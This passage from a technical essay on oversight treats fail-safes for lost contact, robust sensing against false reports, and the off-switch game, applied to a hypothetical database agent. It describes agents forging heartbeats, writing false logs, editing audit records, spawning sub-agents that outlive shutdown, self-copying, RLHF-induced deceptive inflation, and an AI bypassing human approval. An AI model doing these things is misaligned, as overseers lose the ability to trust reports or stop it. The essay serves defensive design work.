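where *M* is the most the estimate can be wrong by and *γ* is the most *h* can change per unit of distance. The proof takes one line. The margins of the true state and the estimate can differ by at most *γM*, so if the estimate's margin is at least *γM*, the true margin is at least zero.

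The one-number model shows what happens when the reports stop. In this example, *a* = 1.5, the noise is up to 0.5 in either direction, and the safe set runs from −20 to 20. The overseer knows *x* exactly at the last report and can still send commands after that.

| Steps without a report | Largest possible error | Where the estimate may be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 to 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −19.5 to 19.5 |
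| 3 | 2.4 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| 5 | 6.6 | −13.4 to 13.4 |
| 7 | 16.1 | −3.9 to 3.9 |
| 8 | 24.6 | Nowhere |

The overseer can keep the system safe for seven steps by steering the estimate to zero. It can't be kept safe for eight steps from any starting point, so the kernel is empty for blackouts longer than seven steps. The system can stay safe through an unlimited blackout only if there is a place where it needs no continuing information, which is the case of zero invariance entropy.

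The region shrinks faster when the state has more dimensions. If the safe set is a ball and the error bound is a fifth of its radius, the region keeps 80 per cent of the safe set's range in one dimension but only about 11 per cent of its volume in ten.

In a simulation by Cosner and colleagues, a Segway drove towards a line it must not cross while its estimated position lagged 0.4 metres behind its true one. An ordinary safety filter let it cross after three seconds, but a version that allowed for the error kept it safe. That version adds a margin that grows with the error bound. Part of the margin also grows with the strength of the command, because an overseer who is unsure of the state is also unsure what a strong command will do.

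A stricter approach, which Agrawal and Panagou also develop, looks for one command that is safe in every state the system might be in, but such a command may not exist. For example, if a pillar could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of a robot's path, swerving either way could be wrong. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports that this approach becomes too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer, while filters that add a margin to a single estimate tend to permit collisions as the error grows.

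Their compromise assumes the worst case for how the system would move without a command, but calculates the command's effect only at the estimated state. A quick check afterwards can certify some of the resulting commands as safe. They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter and then to be less cautious. The network guided a four-legged robot through obstacles despite position errors that caused the robot to collide when it used a standard filter, but the network has no formal safety guarantee.

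### A retreat within the limits of the brakes

A barrier function is useful only if the machine can carry out the commands the function requires. The rule allows the car to approach a wall at 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres away. To keep obeying the rule, the car must then slow down by 5 metres per second every second, but the brakes in the earlier example can slow it by only 3.3.

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by working backwards from a retreat. The designer picks a backup set, a small part of the safe set that is easy to stay in, and a backup controller that steers the system there and holds it. At every moment the safety filter predicts where the backup controller would take the system over the next few seconds, starting from the current estimate. It then draws a tube around the predicted path, wide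 enough to contain the true path. The whole tube has to stay inside the safe set and end inside the backup set.

If the estimate passes this test, the backup controller can always supply a safe command within the machine's limits. The tube usually widens along the path because the initial error grows. In one of the paper's simulations, an object moves along a line and must stay within 2 units of the centre. With the paper's settings, an initial error of 0.2 grows to about 0.48 over the two-second prediction. As more measurements arrive, the error bound falls, the tube narrows and the filter permits more.

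In a second simulation, a spacecraft was not allowed to spin faster than 0.1 radians per second, and its main controller was designed to break that limit. A standard backup filter, which assumes the estimate is correct, let the spacecraft exceed the limit, but the new filter prevented this.

The prediction uses no new measurements, so the system can retreat without them. But staying in the backup set depends on the estimation error remaining bounded there, which van Wijk and colleagues assume. A camera-guided robot, for example, might retreat to a place with plenty of landmarks. They also assume that the equations of motion are exact, and they warn that their general formula may give a tube too wide to be practical for some systems.

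### Turning silence into a stop

A safe retreat is useful only if something starts it. An overseer who has lost contact may be unable to send a stop command, so silence itself has to trigger the fallback. There are several common ways to arrange this:

- With a heartbeat, the overseer's side sends a regular "carry on" signal, and the system starts its fallback when the signals stop arriving.
- A watchdog timer counts down separately from the main program, which has to keep resetting it. If the program hangs, the countdown ends and the timer stops or restarts the machine.
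- An expiring permission works until a set time. After that, the database or tool refuses the agent's commands unless the overseer has renewed the permission.

None of these shows by itself that the overseer can see anything. A script on the engineer's laptop could keep sending heartbeats to the database agent while the log on the screen is blank. The designer could put a new random number in every report and require the next heartbeat to repeat it, so that losing either link stops the heartbeats. A repeated number still doesn't prove that a person has read the report, so the designer might also require the engineer to check the job and renew its permission every half-hour.

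The designer has to decide how much silence to tolerate. Suppose the overseer sends one signal per second and the link loses 10 per cent of them independently. If the system stops after *n* misses in a row, the number of false stops per day is about

86,400 × 0.9 × 0.1^*n*

since there are 86,400 seconds in a day and each run of misses has to follow a signal that arrived.

| Misses in a row before stopping | False stops | Time from last signal to stop | Growth of an error by then, *a* = 1.2 |
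|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 a day | 3 s | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 8 a day | 4 s | 2.1 times |
| 5 | One every 31 hours | 5 s | 2.5 times |
| 6 | One every 13 days | 6 s | 3.0 times |

Each extra second of waiting cuts false stops by a factor of ten. If contact is really lost about once a month, stopping after six misses instead of three avoids about 2,300 false stops for each real one. Stopping after three is better only if the extra three seconds of delay in a real loss would do more harm than all those false stops combined. The system can also respond in stages, for instance by slowing down after three misses and stopping after six.

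Sending signals more often helps if losses are independent. With two signals per second, the system could wait for six misses and still stop within three seconds, and it would stop falsely about once every six days. Sending more often helps much less if losses come in bursts. With one signal per second, the bursty link described earlier, which delivers 99.6 per cent of its messages, would cause about 20 false stops a day even if the system waited for six misses.

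### When a drone loses its link

Aviation has rules for drones that can't simply stop when contact fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an air traffic control procedure for them in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) and added it to its standing order for controllers the following year. A drone counts as having lost its link if either the uplink that carries commands or the downlink that carries its status fails, so the link is lost even when the pilot can still send commands but receives no status reports.

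The drone then follows a flight plan that its operator has already programmed. At a minimum, the plan should give the route, the altitudes, the points where the drone will circle, the communication procedures, and places where it can end its flight if recovery isn't feasible. Many drones also switch their transponder to code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the link is lost. If no one can restore the link, the drone has to end its flight deliberately.

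The fallback has to be predictable because other aircraft are nearby. An FAA study of air traffic controllers recommended that controllers receive the lost-link plan within two minutes and that the drone make no turn for at least four minutes after that, especially if controllers don't have software to help them. The UAS in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advised the FAA, called for standard lost-link procedures in its *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019). It also recommended listing the ground station's phone number in the flight plan so controllers can reach the pilot without using the drone's link.

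### Agents that outlive their supervisor

An AI agent can start other agents, so a fallback that stops only the first one may leave the rest working. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this failure. A supervising agent hands tasks to sub-agents, someone terminates the supervisor, and the sub-agents keep working without supervision.

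One proposed control is recursive shutdown, in which a supervising agent that receives a stop order passes it on to its sub-agents. This works quickly, but it fails if the supervisor can't pass the order on, for example because it has crashed. The proposal therefore also includes a time limit on each agent's life, so that an agent that has lost its supervisor shuts down by itself, and limits on the number of sub-agents, the resources they use and the rate at which they can call other software.

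These limits determine how much agents can do after contact is lost. If ten sub-agents can each make 100 calls a minute and have at most five minutes left, they can make at most 5,000 more calls. But a time limit can fail if each new agent gets a fresh one. An agent with a one-hour limit could start a successor in its last minute, the successor could do the same, and the job might never end. A sub-agent's permission should therefore expire no later than its parent's. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each handover, and an expiry time can be part of that.

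They also say that withdrawing a permission during a long task has to interrupt the agents at work. If the system checks permissions only at the start of a job, the database agent could keep deleting for hours after the engineer has withdrawn its access. The remedy is to check permissions again before every sensitive action.

The study offers an analytical framework and does not test how well these controls work. According to the study, they stop working on the open internet if an agent can copy itself and obtain its own computing power, because no organisation has the authority to shut down every copy. Time limits and caps have to be in place before an agent can do this.

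### When stopping does harm

The main objection to stopping a system whenever contact fails is that stopping can be dangerous, as with a drone in mid-air. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction ends, at roughly 6 to 7 per cent of full power at first, falling to about half a per cent a day later. This decay heat melted much of the core at Three Mile Island after the reactor had shut down.

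Software can also stop at a bad moment. An agent that halts halfway through a payment may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. A designer can prevent this within one database by using a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect all together or not at all. This is harder between organisations. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, the agent's owner can't reverse it alone. Undoing it takes cooperation, a contractual dispute or a court, all of which are much slower than the agent.

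The usual reply is that the fallback should lead to a minimal-risk state, which the designer chooses in advance and which may not be "off". For a car it might be the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on, and for a reactor it is shutdown with the cooling pumps running. The database agent could finish or undo its current transaction, leave the old database in charge and close its connections. Whatever the system, the state has to meet these conditions:

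- The system can reach it from anywhere it is allowed to go, without new reports or commands.
- It stays safe without an overseer for as long as a blackout might last.
- Whatever it depends on, such as fuel or cooling water, doesn't fail along with the link.

Some minimal-risk states are temporary. A drone can circle only until its fuel runs low, so its plan also needs places to end the flight. Losing the drone in an empty field is a much smaller loss than letting it come down wherever the fuel runs out.

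This reply answers the objection only where such a state exists and is close enough to reach. Elsewhere, operators have to decide in advance not to send the system in without reliable contact. Airlines plan for engine failure in this way, keeping twin-engined aircraft within an approved flying time of an airport they could reach on one engine. Such limits can lengthen a route or rule out a job. For an AI agent, they could mean that the engineer must be online before the agent starts any step it can't undo.

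Stopping also does less harm when the steps are small. If the database agent moves all the records in one six-hour operation, a false stop could waste six hours. If it moves them in batches of 1,000 and each batch is a complete transaction, a false stop wastes at most one batch. The designer can therefore use a shorter timeout.

### What the agent must not control

A fallback that the system can ignore offers no more assurance than a stop command it can ignore. If the database agent counts its own missed heartbeats, it might misread the rule, decide that the job is too important to interrupt, or conclude that the silence is a fault. The engineer would then be relying on the agent's judgement when no one can see what the agent is doing.

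For the database job, these parts should therefore work in the same way whatever the agent decides:

- The clock, and the count of missed signals.
- The keys that renew permissions and produce heartbeats.
- The check that refuses commands once a permission has expired.
- The limits on how fast the agent can act and how many sub-agents it can start.
- The steps that lead to the minimal-risk state.

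The last of these is the hardest to separate from the agent, which may be the only part of the system that can finish a half-done job. The database can undo an incomplete transaction without the agent's help, but it can't write to a customer to correct a misleading email. A designer can keep the essential steps simple enough for ordinary software to carry out, and let the agent do more only if it still has permission.

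Administrator rights can let an agent defeat the whole arrangement. If the agent can create new passwords, change the server's clock or edit the gateway's settings, it can extend its own permission. If it can forge heartbeats, it can keep running when the loss of real ones should have stopped it.

With these parts out of the agent's reach, crashing the logging service no longer gains the agent time, because missing reports lead to a stop. An engineer can test this on a copy of the database by disconnecting the overseer's computer in the middle of a job. The agent and every sub-agent it has started should lose access on schedule, even if their instructions tell them to carry on.

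## What if the reports are false instead of missing?

A timeout starts the fallback when reports stop arriving, so a false report that arrives on time does not trigger it. If the database agent writes "backup checked" when it has made no backup, the log looks normal, the heartbeats continue and the engineer renews the agent's permission. Requiring each heartbeat to repeat a random number proves that the link works, but not that the report is true.

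Suppose that in the one-number model *a* is 1.5, the safe set runs from −20 to 20, and *x* is 1. An overseer with a blank screen knows that the error is growing and can retreat in time. If the sensor instead sticks at zero, the overseer sends no correction. Even without noise, *x* leaves the safe set at the eighth step, while the display still reads zero.

Misplaced trust in the red and green job reports can leave an overseer worse off than running every job. An overseer who thinks the reports are right 90 per cent of the time, when they are wrong 90 per cent of the time, scores 2.9 × 0.1 − 2 = −1.71 per job. An overseer who knew how bad the reports were could gain by doing the opposite.

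### How many false sensors an overseer can tolerate

An overseer with several sensors can compare their reports. Suppose five sensors measure the same state, at most two report it falsely, and the rest report it exactly. At least three reports then give the true value, so the majority is right. If three sensors could be false, they might all report the same wrong value and outnumber the two true ones.

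Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved a general version for linear systems without noise, in which each new state is a fixed combination of the old state and the commands. If up to *k* sensors are false, the overseer can work out the state exactly if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*k* sensors are removed. The false readings can take any values at any time, but the set of false sensors must not change. The overseer knows *k* but not which sensors are false.

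The number is 2*k* because the overseer has to rule out every other explanation of the readings. If two states could each explain the readings with at most *k* false sensors, then at most 2*k* sensors are false under at least one explanation. The rest are true under both, so they fit both states. If the rest are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they aren't enough, two different states can produce identical readings. When half or more of the sensors may be false, removing 2*k* leaves none, so exact recovery is impossible.

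How many false sensors the overseer can tolerate depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a car has three position sensors and two speed sensors. One position sensor is enough to locate the car, but speed sensors alone aren't. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so the overseer can tolerate one false sensor. Removing four could leave only a speed sensor, so the overseer can't tolerate two. If two position sensors are wrong by the same 10 metres, they outnumber the third, and the speed readings fit either position.

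### Noticing a false report and correcting it

Noticing that something is wrong takes fewer sensors than working out what is true. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, explain this by comparison with error-correcting codes. If a noise-free system stays observable after the removal of any *θ* sensors but no more, the readings from two different states differ in at least *θ* + 1 sensors. An overseer can therefore detect up to *θ* false sensors, but can correct them only if they number fewer than (*θ* + 1)/2. For sensors that each report the exact state, this gives:

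| Number of sensors | False sensors the overseer can detect | False sensors the overseer can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

An overseer who can stop the system safely only needs to detect that a report is false. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, and the overseer can start the fallback without knowing which. But stopping at any disagreement lets a single faulty sensor stop the system, so this rule suits systems where an unnecessary stop does little harm. To keep steering the system, the overseer needs a third sensor to help identify the false report.

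Noise weakens these results because accurate sensors then disagree too. Suppose there are three sensors, at most one of which gives false readings, and the others are accurate to within 1. The middle reading is still within 1 of the truth, because it either comes from an accurate sensor or falls between the readings of two accurate sensors, whereas one false reading can shift the average by any amount. But the overseer can no longer recover the state exactly, or detect a false reading that stays within the usual spread.

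When the noise is random, Mishra and colleagues run a Kalman filter on each group of sensors that would remain if *k* were false. They accept a group if its readings fit the filter's estimates over a long enough period. The resulting estimate is as accurate as the one the least informative of these groups would give if none of its sensors were false. No method can guarantee better, because the false sensors might contribute no information. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it takes time to establish, which is a drawback for an overseer who has to act quickly.

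The search can also be slow. With 15 sensors, five of which may send false reports, there are 3,003 groups of ten to check. In simulations of that size, a search that used each failed group to rule out others was about ten times faster than checking the groups one by one.

### Acting on several possible states

An overseer who can't identify the false sensor may still know enough to act. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) studies noise-free systems that stay observable when any *k* sensors are removed, but not always when 2*k* are. The readings then leave a finite list of possible states, and the controller looks for a command that is safe in all of them.

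Suppose two sensors in the one-number model read 9 and −6, and one of them is false. With *a* = 1.5 and noise of up to 0.5, *x* will next be near 13.5 or −9 if the overseer does nothing. Both values are inside a safe set that runs from −20 to 20, but the gap between the two possible values grows with each step. If the false readings keep fitting the model, the overseer can keep *x* safe for two steps whichever sensor is false, but perhaps not for a third.

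Some confusion is harmless however long it lasts. Tan and colleagues show that a safe command always exists if the controller could enforce the safety limit with perfect information and if, after any 2*k* sensors are removed, the rest still determine everything the limit depends on. For example, if a truck has to stay in its lane and its sideways position is certain, false readings of its distance along the road don't matter.

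With bounded noise, each possible state becomes a small region. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to this case and tested it on a drone flying inside a virtual fence. False readings led the drone to behave unsafely without the filter but not with it. The guarantee assumes that a command safe for every possible state always exists, which is hard to verify in advance. When the filter found no such command, the drone fell back on a command to stop moving. The number of combinations to check is again a problem. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) offers a faster method for noise-free systems.

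### Disturbances that the sensors cannot reveal

Even when every sensor is accurate, the readings may not reveal that something is wrong. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls a disturbance undetectable if it produces exactly the readings that the undisturbed system would produce from some other starting state.

Suppose an overseer monitors two water tanks through a gauge on tank 1. At every step, half the water in tank 2 drains into tank 1. If the gauge stays at 100 litres, the overseer concludes that tank 2 is empty, since any water in it would raise the level in tank 1. This reasoning is sound as long as nothing disturbs the system. But if tank 2 holds 10 litres and a faulty valve lets 5 litres flow back from tank 1 at every step, each tank gains and loses 5 litres per step, and the gauge still stays at 100.

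Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that undetectable disturbances exist exactly when the system has an invariant zero. In a system that moves in steps, an invariant zero is a factor by which the disturbance and a hidden error can both multiply at every step while the readings look normal. The factor in the tank example is 1 because the hidden 10 litres stay constant. A factor above 1 would be more dangerous because the hidden error would keep growing.

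Test signals don't remove the blind spot. If the overseer pours 20 litres into tank 1, the gauge rises by 20 whether or not the valve is faulty. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that this holds for linear systems in general. Test signals can still expose cruder faults, such as a gauge that repeats old readings.

A gauge on tank 2 or a flow meter on the faulty valve would remove the blind spot. A second gauge on tank 1 would not, though it would help the overseer notice if the first one broke. The overseer therefore needs both duplicate sensors, to catch false readings, and sensors that measure different things, to remove blind spots.

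Knowing the starting state also helps. An overseer who knew that tank 2 held 10 litres would expect tank 1 to rise by 5 and would notice if it didn't. In the second part of the same work, Pasqualetti and colleagues design a monitor that starts from a known state and compares the readings over time with a model's predictions. It detects any disturbance from sources that have no invariant zero. If the starting state is unknown, the monitor may miss disturbances that fade quickly while it is settling. If there is noise, it may also miss disturbances that look like noise.

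Altered commands are a disturbance too, since the system then does something other than what the overseer ordered. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) consider altered commands and false reports together in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*. If up to *r* commands may be altered and up to *s* reports may be false, the overseer can recover the state exactly if and only if the remaining reports determine it after any 2*s* are removed, even when any 2*r* of the commands are unknown. Recovery therefore requires that fewer than half the reports be false, but in some systems it is possible even if every command is altered. For example, an exact reading of the new state is correct whatever command produced that state.

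### Counting sensors for an AI agent

These theorems assume a model of how the readings depend on the state, and such a model is rarely available for an AI agent. But the argument about two explanations doesn't require a linear system, and Mishra and colleagues note that the same counting applies to any noise-free system. If two situations could each explain all the reports with at most *k* of them false, no overseer can use the reports alone to tell which situation is real.

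The counting works only if *k* includes every report that could be false at once. The database agent might produce a log, a summary, a progress bar and answers to the engineer's questions. If the agent is wrong about having made a backup, or is deceiving the engineer about it, all four can be false together, so the engineer should count them as one sensor. If the engineer has no other sensor, agreement between the four reports cannot rule out that they are all false.

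| Report | What could make it false | Separate from the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log, summary and answers | A mistake or deception by the agent | No, these are one source |
| A second AI's review of the agent's log | Whatever made the log false, or an error by the reviewer | No, it has no other evidence |
| The gateway's record of the agent's calls | A fault in the gateway | Yes, if the agent can't edit it |
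| The backup service's list of completed backups | A fault in the backup service | Yes, if the agent can't edit it |

The reviewer can still catch contradictions within the log, but it can't tell a consistent false log from a true one. If the reviewer could query the backup service directly, it would have evidence separate from the log.

Suppose the agent's log reads "backup checked" but the backup service lists no backup. The engineer can't be sure which is wrong, but the disagreement justifies blocking the deletion. To let the job continue despite one false source, the engineer needs a third source, such as a test that restores a few records from the backup. None of these would reveal a misleading email to a customer. To detect that, the engineer needs a record from the mail server that includes the text of the messages.

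If the agent obtains an administrator's password halfway through the job, it may be able to edit the gateway's record and the backup service's list as well. The three sources would then no longer be independent and would count as one. The set of sensors that could be false would also have changed during the job, whereas the theorem requires it to be fixed. Training the agent to report truthfully makes false reports less likely but doesn't add an independent source.

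### When a helpful AI hides information

An AI might limit what people see even if it wants exactly what they want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI assistant who have the same goal. Only the human knows precisely what that goal is, and each sees only part of the world. The assistant interferes with observation if it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects and immediate reward.

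Sharing a goal with the human often gives the assistant a reason to be open. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a report, running it would score −0.5 on average, so the human should do nothing and score 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log may reveal that it failed.

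Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why a helpful assistant might hide something:

- It knows something it can't easily tell the human. If the human is choosing from a list of software versions and only the assistant knows which are compatible, hiding the incompatible ones leads the human to a good choice.
- It wants to learn what the human prefers. If the choices on offer wouldn't reveal this, the assistant may misrepresent them so that the human's choice does.
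- The human makes mistakes. A short summary can lead to better decisions than a full manual.

In a numerical example of the last case, the human chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual gives the exact values, while the summary shows only which setting is better, which leaves the better one with an expected value of 4. Suppose the human is more likely to choose correctly when the expected difference in value is larger, according to a standard formula. With the paper's parameters, the human scores about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual slightly reduces mistakes when the better setting is worth 7 but leads to many more when it is worth 1.

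The first two reasons disappear under certain conditions. If the assistant knows nothing that the human can't see, or can send the human unlimited messages without using time or resources, at least one best joint strategy involves no interference. To learn the human's preferences without interfering, the assistant also needs the human to be able to send messages back or signal those preferences through their choices. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because real messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

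The effect of hiding information depends largely on whether the human knows how the assistant decides what to hide. Someone who knows that it removes only incompatible versions learns from the shorter list which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that when the human takes the assistant's whole strategy into account, at least one of the best joint strategies never reduces the information the human gets. A human who knows the assistant's strategy can still assign correct probabilities to what is happening, even if they are less certain.

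An overseer with a stop button usually lacks that knowledge. A log looks the same whether the assistant left out routine entries to save time or left out evidence of a mistake. Even a perfectly helpful assistant may hide things, so a gap doesn't prove bad intent. But the overseer can't assume the gap is harmless either, unless the omitted entries are available from somewhere the assistant doesn't control. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users turn the interference off.

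### Training on what people can see

Training can reward an AI for looking good instead of doing well. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of the model's behaviour and the training favours whatever they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) found that when those people see only part of what the model did, the training favours the behaviour that looks best to them, given what they believe about the parts they can't see.

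Suppose a step in the database job has failed. A reported failure is worth −5, and a hidden one is worth −6 because someone has to find it later. When the log doesn't mention the step, the evaluator assigns probability *h* to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − *h* to it having skipped the step, which is worth 0. The evaluator therefore values the missing entry at −6*h*. If *h* is below 5/6, this is better than −5, and the training favours hiding failures. With *h* = 0.5, the evaluator values the missing entry at −3, although its true value is −6.

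Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than it would if it behaved as well as possible, and people overestimate it more. Overjustification is the reverse problem, in which the agent makes people underestimate it less but achieves less as a result. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, which leaves no time to plan the next. Sceptical evaluators can cause overjustification, because if they assume a quiet log means the agent did nothing, training may favour long logs that nobody wants to read.

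Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must occur if the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the state determines what the evaluators see. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had limited time or information.

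A training method can do better than standard RLHF if it accounts for the evaluators' limited view. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a method given the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. One of those three successes was partly luck, because the feedback fit more than one goal. Lang and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of the evaluators' beliefs. If the differences between two goals average out over what the evaluators believe may have happened, the evaluators will make the same choices under both goals.

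The model also leaves out agents that write their own reports, because it assumes that what people see depends only on the state of the world. An agent that can write "backup checked" can influence its evaluators more directly.

Separate sources can help during training too. If the evaluators of the database job also saw the database's own error record, they would know about the failure whether or not the agent reported it. They would then value hiding the failure at −6 and reporting it at −5, so training would favour reporting it.

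## Will a helpful AI accept the off-switch when it knows more than the overseer?

An AI that shares the overseer's goals may still hide information or act without asking. Researchers study the second possibility with small games in which an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means waiting for a person to decide.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that is considering one action and has three options. It can take the action without consulting the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*.

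*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. As far as the assistant knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the human refuses in the 40 per cent of cases where the booking's value is negative. In the other 60 per cent the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 is the average loss that the human's refusals prevent.

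The same reasoning gives the general result. A rational human vetoes only actions that would do harm, so waiting is never worse than acting at once. Waiting is also never worse than switching off, because the human approves only actions worth at least as much as doing nothing. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even for a confident robot, though the gain is smaller. If *U* is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 40.5.

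The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about *U*. If the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. Most people are somewhere between these extremes. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain from waiting is

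*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *k*

Here *s* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *k* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if those overrulings were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about its task, and the toddler has little judgement, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

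The main theorem assumes that the human knows whether *U* is above or below zero, which means the human has all the relevant information the robot has and also knows their own preferences. This assumption poorly describes an engineer supervising an AI agent that has read thousands of files the engineer has never opened.

### Private information on both sides

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Their game goes as follows:

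1. Chance picks a state *S*, which covers everything that determines whether the action is a good idea.
2. The human receives one observation and the AI another. Either may be noisy or incomplete, and the two may be related.
3. The AI acts, waits or switches itself off.
4. If the AI waited, the human either lets it act or turns it off.

Both sides then receive the same payoff, *u*ₐ(*S*) if the action happened and *u*ₒ(*S*) if it didn't. Asking carries no penalty, since an action has the same payoff whether or not the human approved it first. Both sides know the rules and the odds. A policy is a rule that gives one side's choice for each observation it might receive. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff.

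In the File Deletion Game, a user wants an AI's help to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The AI writes code that works on only one of them, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

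| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a user on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and should refuse, while a user on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and should approve. The code then runs only in the bottom row, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the optimal pair, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern, while the user decides as before. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

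By acting without asking, the AI changes the outcome in only one of the four cases, legacy code on version 1.0. That user would have refused the code, even though it worked, for fear that it was modern. A user on version 2.0 would have approved the legacy code anyway and lost 1. Both players are rational and want the same thing, yet the AI bypasses the off-switch half the time. The user's veto is still valuable, because an AI that had to decide everything alone could achieve a payoff of only 0.5.

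### When one side can decide alone

One side's observation is redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the other side's observation provides. For example, the database agent's observation would be redundant if the agent saw only a blurred copy of what the engineer sees. Garber and colleagues proved that if the AI's observation is redundant, at least one optimal pair has the AI always wait. If the human's observation is redundant, at least one optimal pair has the AI never wait.

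The original off-switch game is a case of the first kind, since the robot knows nothing about *U* that the human doesn't. The new result is more general because the human doesn't have to know everything. For example, if neither the engineer nor the agent can tell whether a backup disk is about to fail, the engineer can still make the decision alone, as long as the agent knows nothing relevant that the engineer doesn't.

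When the human sees nothing the AI doesn't already know, waiting for approval may also be optimal, but only as a formality. The AI could propose only actions it knows are good, and the human could approve them all. The payoff would be the same as if the AI had acted alone, but a record of the approvals would look like perfect deference.

### Better information can mean less waiting

More information for either side never lowers the payoff of the best pair. Here, one set of observations is more informative than another if adding noise to each side's observations separately would turn the first set into the second. The noise must be added separately because combining the two sides' observations can give the human new information even when detail is lost. Suppose each side sees one of two tossed coins, and the action pays 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The best pair averages 0.75.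 Telling the human only whether the coins differ, and the AI nothing, raises the average to 1, even though anyone who saw both coins could work out whether they differ.

Garber and colleagues use a second file-deletion example to show that an AI does not always defer more when the human learns more, even though it can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. In this example, the user's version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the AI's code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

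| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

First suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. The user approves on version 2 and refuses on version 1, because the four payoffs in the top two rows average −0.75. The AI's best policy is always to wait, which has an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Running code A without asking would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

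If the user can now see the full version number, a user on 1.1 faces an average payoff of +0.5 and approves, while a user on 1.0 still refuses. If the AI always waited, the payoff would rise to 7/6. But the user on 1.1 now approves code A as well, so the loss of 2 occurs whether or not the AI waits. Running code A without waiting therefore changes the outcome only for users on 1.0, who gain 1. The optimal AI runs code A without waiting and waits only with code B, for a payoff of 8/6 = 4/3. Giving the user better information has raised the payoff by a third and halved how often the AI waits.

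Giving the AI less information can have the same effect. Suppose an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but may introduce new ones. The programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

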